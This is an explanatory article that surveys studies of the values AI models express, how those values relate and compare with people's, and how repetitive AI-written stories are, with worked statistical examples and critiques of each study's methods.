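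A fixed list can't reveal values its author left out. Clarity, thoroughness and transparency are among the five most common values in Claude's replies, and none has an obvious place among Schwartz's ten. A coder would have to ignore them or force them into a category that doesn't fit. Helpfulness might go under benevolence, which would then cover both comforting a grieving friend and shortening a product title. Huang and colleagues go further and doubt that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" means much. Their doubt may be too strong if the score only summarises the responses, but it's a fair warning against reading the score as a human personality trait.

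*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) shows that a list of values can fit some texts better than others. The study collected morals that people drew from stories, had GPT-4o write its own, and used a language model to code which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed. With GPT-4o as the coder, 35.9% of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with 2.6% of the model's. With Gemini as the coder, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. Both coders placed a larger share of the human morals outside the list, and the study suggests that models may signal common values more explicitly than people do. But the share of human morals outside the list was about seven times as high with GPT-4o as with Gemini, so it reflects the choice of coder at least as much as the morals themselves.

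Like Anthropic, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) turned Huang's labels into a fixed list for a later study, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, but they also applied it to other companies' models. They selected 48 categories that suited everyday moral disputes and had three models debate who was to blame in 1,000 such disputes. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash appealed more often to empathetic dialogue. They caution that the categories come from ordinary chats with a single family of models. A value that never appeared in Claude's replies would have no category, even if it appeared constantly in another model's.

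People can also build categories from the bottom up by reading conversations. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) examined a career-advice chatbot that a European public employment service launched in 2024. From 16,908 sessions, the researchers picked out 187 ethically sensitive conversations containing 593 replies. They identified nine core values and 32 ways in which the replies fell short of them. Because they chose difficult cases, their results can't show how common these failures were. But they did record failures to meet a value, which Huang's labels leave out. In a list of expressed values, a reply that sounds truthful but is wrong would still be counted as expressing accuracy.

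### The same questions for models and people

To compare models with people under a single coding rule, researchers need human text on the same subjects. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses text from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and strangers decide whether they were in the wrong. Each comment gives a verdict and usually a reason.

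The team collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Models train on a lot of Reddit text and might recognise the format, so the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as an ordinary dilemma. They then asked the same model three times whether each rewrite seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never recognised. These had 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each.

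They then asked ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, whether the behaviour in each dilemma was acceptable and why. They posed each dilemma to the models as many times as it had human judgements. All of these models are now old, and the gap may be a different size in current ones.

The gap in verdicts is the difference between the share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers that gave that verdict. If 60% of people accept it and a model always does, the gap is 40 percentage points. The GPT models had the smallest average gap of any family, at about 25 points, and a panel that mixed all the models had a gap of 22. The gap grew as people disagreed more. It was about 34 points for the GPT models on the most contested dilemmas, because even the best models tended to repeat one verdict, usually "acceptable".

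Russo and colleagues compared the reasons by running the same value-extraction model on the human and machine explanations, which produced 3,783 different expressions. Clustering reduced these to 73 groups, which five people then revised into a final list of 60 values. The groups were only weakly separated, with a best score of 0.09 on a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1, so the final boundaries depend a good deal on human judgement.

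| Value | Share of mentions in models' explanations | Share of mentions in human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| responsibility | 3.2% | not in top ten |
| freedom | not in top ten | 2.1% |
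| **Total for the top ten** | **81.6%** | **35.2%** |

Models and people share nine of their top ten values. The top ten make up more than four fifths of the models' mentions but only about a third of people's, with the rest of people's mentions spread over the other fifty values. Comparing only the rankings would miss this difference and suggest that models reason much as people do.

The team also measured how evenly mentions were spread across values within each dilemma, using *normalised entropy*. This is 0 when every mention is of the same value and 1 when all the values are equally common. With four values, for example, shares of 25% each give 1, and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 0.68. The average was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was wider in the contested cases. This gap is smaller than the one in the table. People discussing a single conflict also tend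 to raise the same few points. Much of the gap in the table may come from models using the same values in one dilemma after another.

Russo and colleagues also list the ten values that models under-use most. Inclusivity has the largest difference, at 41%, followed by convenience (19%), communication (about 16%), protection (14%) and prosperity (12%). The other five are happiness, consideration, emotionality, self-care and child welfare. Several of these values are mundane. A commenter may say that a plan was inconvenient, or that the two sides should have talked, where a model appeals to autonomy.

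The names on the list are more informative than the percentages, which are hard to interpret. Values outside the top ten make up about 65% of human mentions and 18% of the models', so some of them must be at least 250% more common in the human explanations. The percentages may compare raw counts instead of shares, which would shrink the differences if models mention more values per explanation.

Some gap would also be likely even if models' moral reasoning were as varied as people's, because the comparison sets many commenters against a handful of models. One person who answered the same question 32 times would also repeat themselves. Models told to play people of different ages and genders came no closer to people's verdicts than the best models did without these roles. The commenters had also read the original posts, while the models saw rewritten versions that may have lost some of the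 details people reacted to. Informal comments are probably harder to label, which would spread them over more categories. None of this seems likely to explain why autonomy is four times as prominent in the models' explanations.

The narrowness is at least partly a default that instructions can change. Russo and colleagues estimated how often commenters used each value on each topic, drew a few values at random in those proportions, and told the model to reason from them. The share of the top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and entropy rose to 0.52. Some of that is unsurprising, since a model given a list of values will tend to mention them. The drop in the verdict gap, from 22 points to 8, is more telling, although the team took the proportions from the same comments it used to score the result.

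They tried the same method with the six categories of moral foundations theory from psychology, which include care, fairness, loyalty and authority. This did not improve on the other methods. The 60 values drawn from the explanations were more useful for this purpose than the six categories.

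## How are the relations between values measured?

Two models can mention the same values equally often but handle them differently. Suppose each mentions security in 30% of its career advice and growth in 30%. One model might always mention the two together and weigh them against each other, while the other mentions security to some users and growth to others. Gerbner's fourth question, what is related to what, is about this difference.

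### Values and the situations they go with

The easiest relation to measure is the one between a value and a kind of request, such as "healthy boundaries" and relationship advice. To measure how unusual such a pairing is, Huang and colleagues used the *adjusted Pearson residual*:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

O is the number of conversations in which the value and the task occur together, and E is the number expected if they were independent. The value occurs in a proportion p of all conversations, and the task in a proportion q.

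In an invented set of 10,000 conversations, the user asks for relationship advice in 500, the reply expresses "healthy boundaries" in 400, and 120 have both. Relationship advice makes up 5% of the set, so if the value had no connection with the task, about 5% of the 400, or 20, would be relationship advice. The observed count is 100 higher. The formula's denominator is √(20 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 4.27, which is roughly how far the count would stray from 20 by chance. Dividing 100 by 4.27 gives a residual of about 23.4.

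A raw percentage would be less informative. "Healthy boundaries" appears in 24% of the relationship conversations, but helpfulness might too, since it was nearly that common across the real study. The two values would then look equally typical of relationship advice, even though "healthy boundaries" is six times as common there as expected and helpfulness is about as common there as everywhere else.

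Another option is the odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the value inside and outside the task. It accounts for the value's overall frequency but becomes erratic when values are rare. In the invented set, the odds ratio for "healthy boundaries" is 10.4. A value that occurs in only two of the 10,000 conversations, one of them relationship advice, would have an odds ratio of 19 because of that one conversation, but a residual of only 2.9.

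If a value and a task are unrelated, the residual behaves like a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero and lands beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5% of the time. That threshold is reasonable for one comparison, but if researchers test 3,307 values against a task, about 165 will pass by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For 3,307 comparisons, this gives the threshold of 4.33 used in the study. Testing 20 tasks at once would raise it to about 4.95, but this would hardly affect the main results. The residual was 24.55 for "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial historical events, and 20.73 for "creative collaboration" in science fiction writing.

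Residuals grow with the number of conversations as well as the strength of an association, so they don't quite support Huang and colleagues' description of the first of these associations as stronger than the second. A value one-tenth as common as "healthy boundaries", with 40 conversations in total and 12 in relationship advice, would also be six times as common there as expected, but its residual would be only 7.3. The residual is better at showing that an association exists than at showing how large it is, so it helps to report the ratio of O to E as well.

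The bell curve is also a poor approximation for very rare values. If both conversations in the earlier example were relationship advice, the residual would be 6.2, well above the threshold. But this would happen by chance about once in 400 times, often enough to produce several false alarms among thousands of values.

The same statistic works for pairs of a user's value and a value in the reply. When users expressed "competence", Claude's replies were unusually likely to express "accountability" and "humility". When users expressed "deception", mostly while trying to obtain harmful or explicit material, the replies tended to express "ethical integrity", "harm prevention" and "honesty". A total count for honesty would not show that Claude sometimes expresses it when opposing what the user wants.

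Two values can both be typical of a task without appearing together. For example, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" are both typical of relationship advice, but one reply may urge the first and another reply the second. To learn which values occur together, researchers have to look within individual conversations.

### Reducing many values to a few axes

A list of 339 values contains 57,291 pairs, too many to examine one by one. *Dimensionality reduction* replaces many measurements with a few summary scores that preserve as much as possible of the differences between conversations. The best-known version is principal component analysis.

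Suppose a coder checks ten replies for warmth, encouragement, rigor and accuracy. Four replies express only warmth and encouragement, four express only rigor and accuracy, one expresses all four values, and one expresses none. A reply gains one point each for warmth and encouragement and loses one point each for rigor and accuracy. The first four replies score +2, the next four score −2, and the last two score 0.

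Principal component analysis finds the set of weights, of a fixed overall size, that spreads the replies out the most. Here it would give equal weights with opposite signs, as in this scoring. The resulting score accounts for 80% of the combined variance of the four labels. The other 20% is the difference between the reply with all four values and the reply with none. Both are in the middle of the scale, but a second score that counts how many values a reply expresses would separate them.

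A *value axis* is a scale with a group of values at each end. Anthropic built four for its July 2026 study of 309,815 Claude.ai conversations. *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news article in The Decoder, dates the conversations to two weeks in May 2026. The sample included only subjective tasks and drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the site, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Because every language has the same weight, the study's averages are not averages for Claude.ai as a whole.

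The axes also depend on the study's controls for task, topic and user values. Such controls usually work by predicting how likely a value is in a given type of conversation and analysing only the departures from that prediction. For example, if warmth appears in 60% of replies about wedding speeches and 10% of replies about code, a warm reply about code departs much further from the prediction than a warm reply about a wedding speech. Without controls, the main axis might have mostly separated programming from personal advice.

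These are the four axes, with the values that contribute most to each end.

| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–Caution | accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences, engagement | responsible communication, responsibility, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth–Rigor | positive framing, warmth, positivity, encouragement | rigor, accuracy, transparency, efficiency |
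| Depth–Brevity | nuance, depth and substance, user empowerment, critical thinking | brevity, respect for preferences, compliance, accommodation |
| Candor–Execution | intellectual honesty, honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | results orientation, optimization, action orientation, order |

The researchers named the axes to summarize the values on them, but the axes overlap more than the names suggest. Accommodation and respect for preferences are near the top of the list for both deference and brevity, and transparency counts toward both rigor and candor. If a new model became more accommodating and nothing else changed, it would move on two axes.

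### What four axes leave out

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. According to The Decoder, this is 15% of the variation that remains after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values.

If all 339 values varied equally and independently, four axes would capture about 4/339, or 1.2%, of the variation. These four capture 15%, so they reflect real regularities in which values occur together. But they miss the other 85%, and two replies with the same position on all four axes could have few values in common. Some of the missing variation is probably chance and labelling error, and some must come from specialised values that matter in only a few conversations. For each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than the average, so a model could stop expressing one of them and its position on that axis would barely change.

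Values at opposite ends of an axis can also appear in the same reply. The Decoder reports that more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigor, but that depth could appear alongside brevity, and candor alongside execution. This is a normal result of the mathematics. Suppose long replies get more labels of every kind, so that honesty and results orientation often appear together. The first axis might then simply measure the number of labels. After accounting for that, the next axis could measure whether a reply has more of one value than the other. Honesty and results orientation would then be at opposite ends of that axis, even though they often occur in the same reply.

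A position on an axis is a balance between two groups of values. If a model leans toward candor, its replies may contain more candor than usual, less execution, or both. A reply that admits uncertainty about a tax rule and then sets out a polished plan could fall in the middle of the axis, and so could a reply that does neither.

### Differences between models and languages

To profile each model, Anthropic averaged the positions of its conversations. The figures below are in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

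| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–Caution | 0.14 toward deference | 0.09 toward deference | 0.24 toward caution |
| Warmth–Rigor | 0.17 toward warmth | 0.10 toward rigor | toward rigor |
| Depth–Brevity | 0.14 toward brevity | 0.08 toward brevity | 0.23 toward depth |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans toward candor and Opus 4.6 toward execution. Even on the deference–caution axis, where the models differ most, the choice of model accounts for only about 3% of the variation between conversations.

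Anthropic's figures suggest that Opus 4.7 leans slightly less toward rigor than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans furthest that way. Each model supplied a third of the conversations, so the three positions on an axis should average about zero, as they do in the first and third rows of the table. For the rigor axis to average zero, Opus 4.7 would have to be about 0.07 toward rigor.

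The labelling model also wrote a short description of how each value appeared in a conversation, which makes the positions somewhat more concrete. Sonnet 4.6 often affirmed users' ideas, matched their tone, joked and offered comfort without judgment. Opus 4.6 answered directly and kept to what was asked. Opus 4.7 challenged false assumptions, criticised users' work frankly, explained its reasoning and warned of risks users hadn't asked about.

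These profiles match what users and Anthropic's staff had already said about the models, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the method measures something real. The Decoder points out that agreement with the company's own descriptions is not an independent check. Users' complaints that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models are better evidence, though these users may also have read what others say about it.

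The models differ most on deference–caution and depth–brevity, the two axes that vary least across languages. Claude's replies in different languages vary most on warmth–rigor and candor–execution.

| Axis | Languages furthest toward the first end | Languages furthest toward the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–Caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth–Rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
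| Depth–Brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor–Execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

In Hindi and Arabic, the replies show warmth through polite language, playfulness and praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian, they more often correct details and ask for evidence. Anthropic gives the example that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of how good the plan is.

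It is unclear why the values Claude expresses differ between languages. Anthropic's efforts to give Claude consistent values may work better in languages with more training data. The type of text matters too, since a lot of professional writing in a language's data could make Claude's replies more formal. Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language, which some users would want. Finally, the labelling model may judge the same behaviour differently in different languages, which the study tried to test with translated conversations.

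### How AI and human debaters arrange values

Anthropic's axes compare Claude only with Claude, so they can't show whether people would combine the same values in the same way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* by comparing human and AI formal debates. They took one human debate on each of 60 topics from ORCHID, a collection of 1,218 Chinese competitive debates. Five AI systems then debated the same topics, writing one speech at a time, with the same turn structure and similar speech lengths. Four were general models (GPT-5.4, Claude-3.6 Sonnet, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2), and the fifth was R-Debater, a debating system the researchers had built.

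A machine coder picked out the reasons given in each speech and scored every reason from 0 to 1 on each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers rescaled each reason's scores to add up to 1, then averaged them over each speech, each side's speeches and the whole debate to get a value profile at each level. A speech's profile might be 60% universalism, 30% benevolence and 10% security.

The AI debates covered slightly more of the ten values than the human debates did. A value counts as covered if it made up at least 5% of a debate's profile. By this measure, the human debates covered 4.9 values on average, and the AI systems averaged between 5.4 and 5.6. Much of the difference comes from debates about matters of fact, where the human average was 4.45 and the AI averages ranged from 5.10 to 5.85. In debates about what is good or right, the human average was 5.25, and two of the AI systems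 averaged about the same.

The larger difference is in how the values are spread out. Li and colleagues measure this with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is each value's share of a profile, and the sum runs over all ten values. Russo and colleagues normalised the entropy to a maximum of 1, but this version is unscaled. With natural logarithms, a speech split equally between two values has an entropy of 0.69, and one split equally among four has an entropy of 1.39.

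| Level | Human debates | AI debates |
|---|---|---|
| Single speech | 1.25 | 1.47 to 1.55 |
| One side's speeches combined | 1.54 | 1.59 to 1.65 |
| Whole debate | 1.65 | 1.71 to 1.76 |

The middle row leaves out GPT-5.4 and Claude-3.6 Sonnet because their published figures for one side are probably a mistake. Those figures match the ones for the whole debate to three decimal places, which could happen only if the two sides appealed to exactly the same mix of values.

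The gap between human and AI debaters in the variety of values they use is widest within single speeches. If the study used natural logarithms, a human speech is as varied as one that covers 3.5 values equally, and an AI speech is as varied as one that covers 4.3 to 4.7. Over a whole debate, the figures are closer, at about 5.2 for humans and 5.5 to 5.8 for the AI systems. Human debaters concentrate on a few values at a time and bring in others in later speeches, while the AI systems include most of their values in every speech.

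In the debate on whether love is a necessity for humanity, for example, the human speakers kept returning to dignity and people's need to feel recognised, which the coder classed as universalism and benevolence. R-Debater said that love shapes personality, holds society together, brings pleasure, requires sacrifice and allows free choice. Each point is sensible, but together they cover most of the values on Schwartz's list.

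The researchers also measured how consistent a side's profile was from one of its speeches to the next, with 1 meaning no change. The human debates scored 0.83 and the AI systems between 0.92 and 0.95. The higher scores aren't necessarily better, since a human team may change its argument because an opponent has made a strong point.

Superficial features of the text do not explain the gap in single speeches. Li and colleagues adjusted for length, number of reasons, variety of vocabulary, repetition and similarity to the human debate, and entropy was still 0.25 higher in the AI speeches (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.30). The machine coder is a more serious concern, because human annotators confirmed only 74% of the values it assigned. If it wrongly assigns values more often in polished AI prose than in human speeches, some of the gap is an artefact.

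Human readers noticed a similar difference, though. The team asked 120 members of university debate teams to rate debates on a seven-point scale without knowing who had produced them. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the human debaters for making its values clear (6.01 to 5.77) but lower for keeping them focused (5.47 to 5.91). When judges compared a human debate directly with an AI one, they chose the human debate as more focused 74% of the time. They may have guessed which debates were human, since the human debates scored 6.42 for resembling human debate and no AI system scored above 5.36.

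Some of the study's other comparisons lack a baseline. The AI debates shared about two of their three most prominent values with the human debate on the same topic. It's hard to say whether this is low without knowing how many of these values two human debates on the same topic would share. ORCHID has more than twice as many debates as topics, so the researchers could probably have measured this.

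These results and the narrow range of values that Russo and colleagues found in models' explanations can both hold, because that study pooled the comments of many people, while the debate study compares one text with another. A model can put more values into each text than a person would and still use much the same mix every time, which would make a large collection of its texts look narrow.

### Asking models to rank values

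None of these methods directly measures which values take priority over others. Even if two values appear together in every reply, that doesn't show which one a user would pick if they had to choose. Questionnaires often have the same weakness, because people can rate every value as very important.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a technique from psychology called a *Q-sort*. They wrote 140 moral statements based mainly on Schwartz's 19 values and asked 35 people to sort them into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column has a fixed number of places (8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8), so once the top column is full, adding a statement means moving another out. The participants lived in 22 countries and had 17 native languages, though all the statements were in English.

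Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families did an equivalent task. Each ranked all 140 statements from first to last, and a program put the top eight in the highest column, the next twelve in the second, and so on. Every model did this ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random its output is, producing 240 model sorts.

The researchers then looked for people who had sorted the statements in similar ways and found three viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). They worked out a typical sort for each viewpoint. A statement's places in the three typical sorts are its coordinates on a three-dimensional map, where two statements are close together if they have similar priority in each viewpoint.

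They made a similar map for each model and compared it with the human one in two ways. The first rotates one map to fit the other as closely as possible and then correlates the coordinates. Because of this fitting, even unrelated maps tend to score a little above zero. The second compares the distances between all 9,730 pairs of statements to check whether pairs far apart on one map are also far apart on the other. For both measures, 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for six of the models at temperature 0.

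| Model | Consistency between repeated sorts | Match after rotation | Match of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | undefined | undefined |

No model came close to the human map. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models organise values differently from this group of people, and that a model can be consistent without being similar to humans.

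The method used to build the maps makes this conclusion doubtful. The human map reflects disagreements between people with different outlooks, but each model's map reflects differences between its own ten attempts at the same task, which may be little more than random variation. A model that gave the same ranking all ten times would have no differences to analyse, so its score would be undefined even if that ranking were typical of a human viewpoint. Qwen3-8B's score was undefined because it gave the same ranking every time. The three models whose maps best matched the human one at temperature 0 were also the three least consistent, as one might expect if the method depends on inconsistency.

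A simpler test compares a model's average ranking with the typical sort for each human viewpoint and takes the best match. The median correlation across the models and temperatures was 0.14, and the highest was 0.33. These figures, which don't depend on the maps, also suggest that the models' priorities differ from those of the people in the study.

But the rankings may not reflect stable priorities. Ranking 140 statements in a single response is an unusual task, and the result could depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the statements appeared. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under different wordings had a correlation of only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at the higher temperature. Each wording had just three runs, so these figures are rough. Still, GPT-5.1's rankings matched each other about as poorly as the models'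 rankings matched people's.

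## What kind of world appears in stories written by AI?

Asking a chatbot to rank 140 moral statements is unusual, but requests for fiction are common in the WildChat logs. Stories also show defaults that advice doesn't. If a user doesn't specify where a story happens, who is in it or what goes wrong, the model has to fill in those details. Across thousands of stories, the details that recur show how the model portrays ordinary life.

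### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in all. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", and only the nationality changed. They included the word "potential" because without it the model often summarised existing novels in early tests and usually wrote in the country's own language in later ones, which would have made the stories harder to compare.

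The stories total almost 20 million words, about as many as 200 novels, so the researchers combined word counts with close reading. A program reduced English words to their dictionary forms, dropped very common words such as "the", and counted the rest for each country. The most frequent word overall was "heart", followed by words such as "story", "feel", "spirit" and "village".

The researchers also used the counts to decide what to read more closely. Palestinian stories used "tree" and "stand" far more than any others. To see why, the researchers drew word trees, which are diagrams of the phrases that follow a chosen word. In the Palestinian stories, people stand together, stand firm and stand up for something, while in the Norwegian ones "stand" is mostly a neutral description. A frequency table doesn't show this difference, and someone reading only the Palestinian stories wouldn't know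 that they used the word unusually often.

Rettberg did most of the close reading, covering the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories and samples from many other countries. After about ten stories from a country, the same material kept recurring.

In most of the American stories, a woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in the big city. A childhood friend or elderly neighbour tells her that people are leaving, that the locals have lost touch with their history, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian version, a girl in a village by a fjord meets a forest spirit who warns that people and nature are out of balance, and she brings the village together to put it right. In a story for Ghana, the young people care only about smartphones and the city until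 the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some Indian protagonists want to leave their village to get an education, but many of them come back.

Even the titles repeat. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines".

The stories contain plenty of local scenery, such as fjords and olive trees, but the plot isn't local. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the best-known Norwegian folktales have the opposite plot. In these tales, the hero, the Ash Lad, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going home.

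Romance is almost absent, and the American stories contain no explicit politics or religion. Conflict is mild and ends in reconciliation. The words "gun" and "kill" don't appear in the Palestinian stories, and "war" is rare. In one of the bleaker stories, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, protests spread to cities around the world, and a peace agreement lets everyone return. The Israeli stories have vaguer opponents, such as a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. Any one of these stories would be a reasonable choice for an author, but almost all of them end in much the same way.

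The evidence for the plot comes from reading a fraction of the 11,800 stories, so it is weaker than the size of the collection suggests. Rettberg and Wigers don't count how many stories include a homecoming or a love affair, though a coder could have done so with a short list of yes-or-no questions. Asking for "a Norwegian story" also invites national symbols and heritage. The study tested only one small model, which is now old.

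### Asking 304 questions about each story

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared stories by newer models with stories by people. They took 10,272 short stories from published anthologies and had a Gemini model infer a writing prompt that could have led to each one. They then gave every prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models refused 24 times, which left 61,608 stories, including the originals, with an average length of 4,753 words.

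They built their codebook from 600 of the stories, six versions of each of 100 premises. GPT-5.1 first converted each story into a form with ten headings from narrative theory, such as plot, setting and time. It then compared the forms for each premise and turned the differences into questions with fixed answers. Using the forms kept the comparison focused on what happens in a story instead of how the sentences sound. One question asks how often the narrative jumps across time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three rounds produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304. Gemini 3 Flash then read every story in full and answered all 304 questions about it. People who checked a small sample mostly agreed with its answers.

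These are some of the larger differences.

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| The resolution is inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Bodily sensations and metaphors convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
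| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

The AI stories explain too much and keep to one tidy plot. When a character grieves, the narrator typically ends by stating what the character has learned. The human stories have more flashbacks, loose ends and ambiguous endings. But these are differences of degree, since about half of the human narrators explain the theme too. The questions also came from a search for differences, so they can't measure how much the stories have in common.

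Russell and colleagues then trained a program to tell human from AI stories using only the answers. They excluded 47 questions that touched on style, leaving 257 about the narrative itself. On 8,262 stories from prompts not used in training, the program's *macro-F1* was 93.2%.

This measure starts with two figures for each class of story. For the human class, precision is the share of stories labelled human that really are human, and recall is the share of human stories that the program finds. F1 combines them:

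F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for AI stories. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because five sixths of the stories are by AI. A program that always answered "AI" would be right 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 45%, because its F1 would be 0.91 for AI stories and 0 for human ones.

Just 30 of the questions were enough for a score of 84.8%. Programs that read the raw text scored up to 99.9%, so wording is still the best way to detect AI writing, though it is easier to disguise than narrative features. When the researchers had clichés and purple prose edited out of 278 Gemini stories, the narrative program's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

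Stories also differ by model. Answers to the narrative questions can be used to predict which of the six sources wrote a story, with a macro-F1 of 68.4%, compared with 16.7% by chance. Events escalate least in Claude's stories, and 62% of them honour and extend literary tradition, compared with 39% to 56% for the other sources. Gossip moves the plot in 64% of GPT's stories, compared with 44% to 55% for the other sources. The settings are bleak and oppressive in 88% of Gemini's stories. Kimi's stories have the fewest distinctive features.

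Gemini's settings are much bleaker than GPT-4o-mini's friendly small towns. Much of the difference probably comes from the premises, which were taken from published fiction, where stories tend to start with trouble. Yet Gemini's stories also have the tidiest endings of the six sources, so a prompt can apparently make a story's world darker without making its ending less tidy.

Human stories are also more varied, though it's hard to say by how much. Russell and colleagues treated the answers as coordinates and found that human stories lie about a fifth farther from their own average than AI stories do from theirs. They also ranked stories by rarity, measured as the distance to the 25 most similar stories in the collection. The human version was the rarest of the six 57.8% of the time, but this probably exaggerates the difference, because five sixths of the collection is by AI and an AI story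 therefore has many more of its own kind nearby. The human stories also have many authors, while each AI group comes from a single model. Finally, the models worked from a summary of the plot and the human authors didn't, and people who did might write tidier stories too.

### Sameness within and between models

A program can tell two groups of stories apart even if both are equally varied. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) tests for repetition more directly by comparing stories with each other. The study used 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. Each prompt had two human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that neither writer was likely to have influenced the other, and two stories from each of ten models. An annotator saw one reference story and two candidates, and chose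 the candidate whose narrative was more similar to the reference.

Two people judged each of 100 such sets, and they agreed 86% of the time. When one model wrote the reference and the candidates were by a human and a different model, the judges chose the other model's story 91% of the time.

The researchers automated the task for the full set of 53,240 comparisons. GPT-5 extracted each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model measured how similar these were. The method agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time. When the reference was by an AI and one of the two candidates was by a human, the method chose the human story only 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the method usually chose that candidate, in most cases 80% to 90% of the time for the larger models. But when the reference and one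 candidate were both by humans, it chose the human candidate only 30.8% of the time.

A human story is usually closer to an AI story than to another human story. We would expect this if the AI stories are near the average and the human stories are scattered around it, which is how Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results for the leading models. Suppose two human stories are at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and an AI story is at 5. Each human story is then 5 away from the AI story and 10 away from the other human story.

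Comparing two stories by one model with stories by two different people is somewhat unfair, because two stories by the same person might also resemble each other. Comparing stories by different models avoids this problem, and those stories are also similar to each other.

*Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the metaphors about time, looked for the same effect beyond fiction. It collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat and sent 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. It measured the similarity of two responses by comparing their embeddings, with 1 meaning that the embeddings point in the same direction. Among the 25 models it covers in detail, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen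 models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, whoever writes them. A later version of the study acknowledges that unrelated responses aren't a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original study's tests. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity comes from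 answering the same question.

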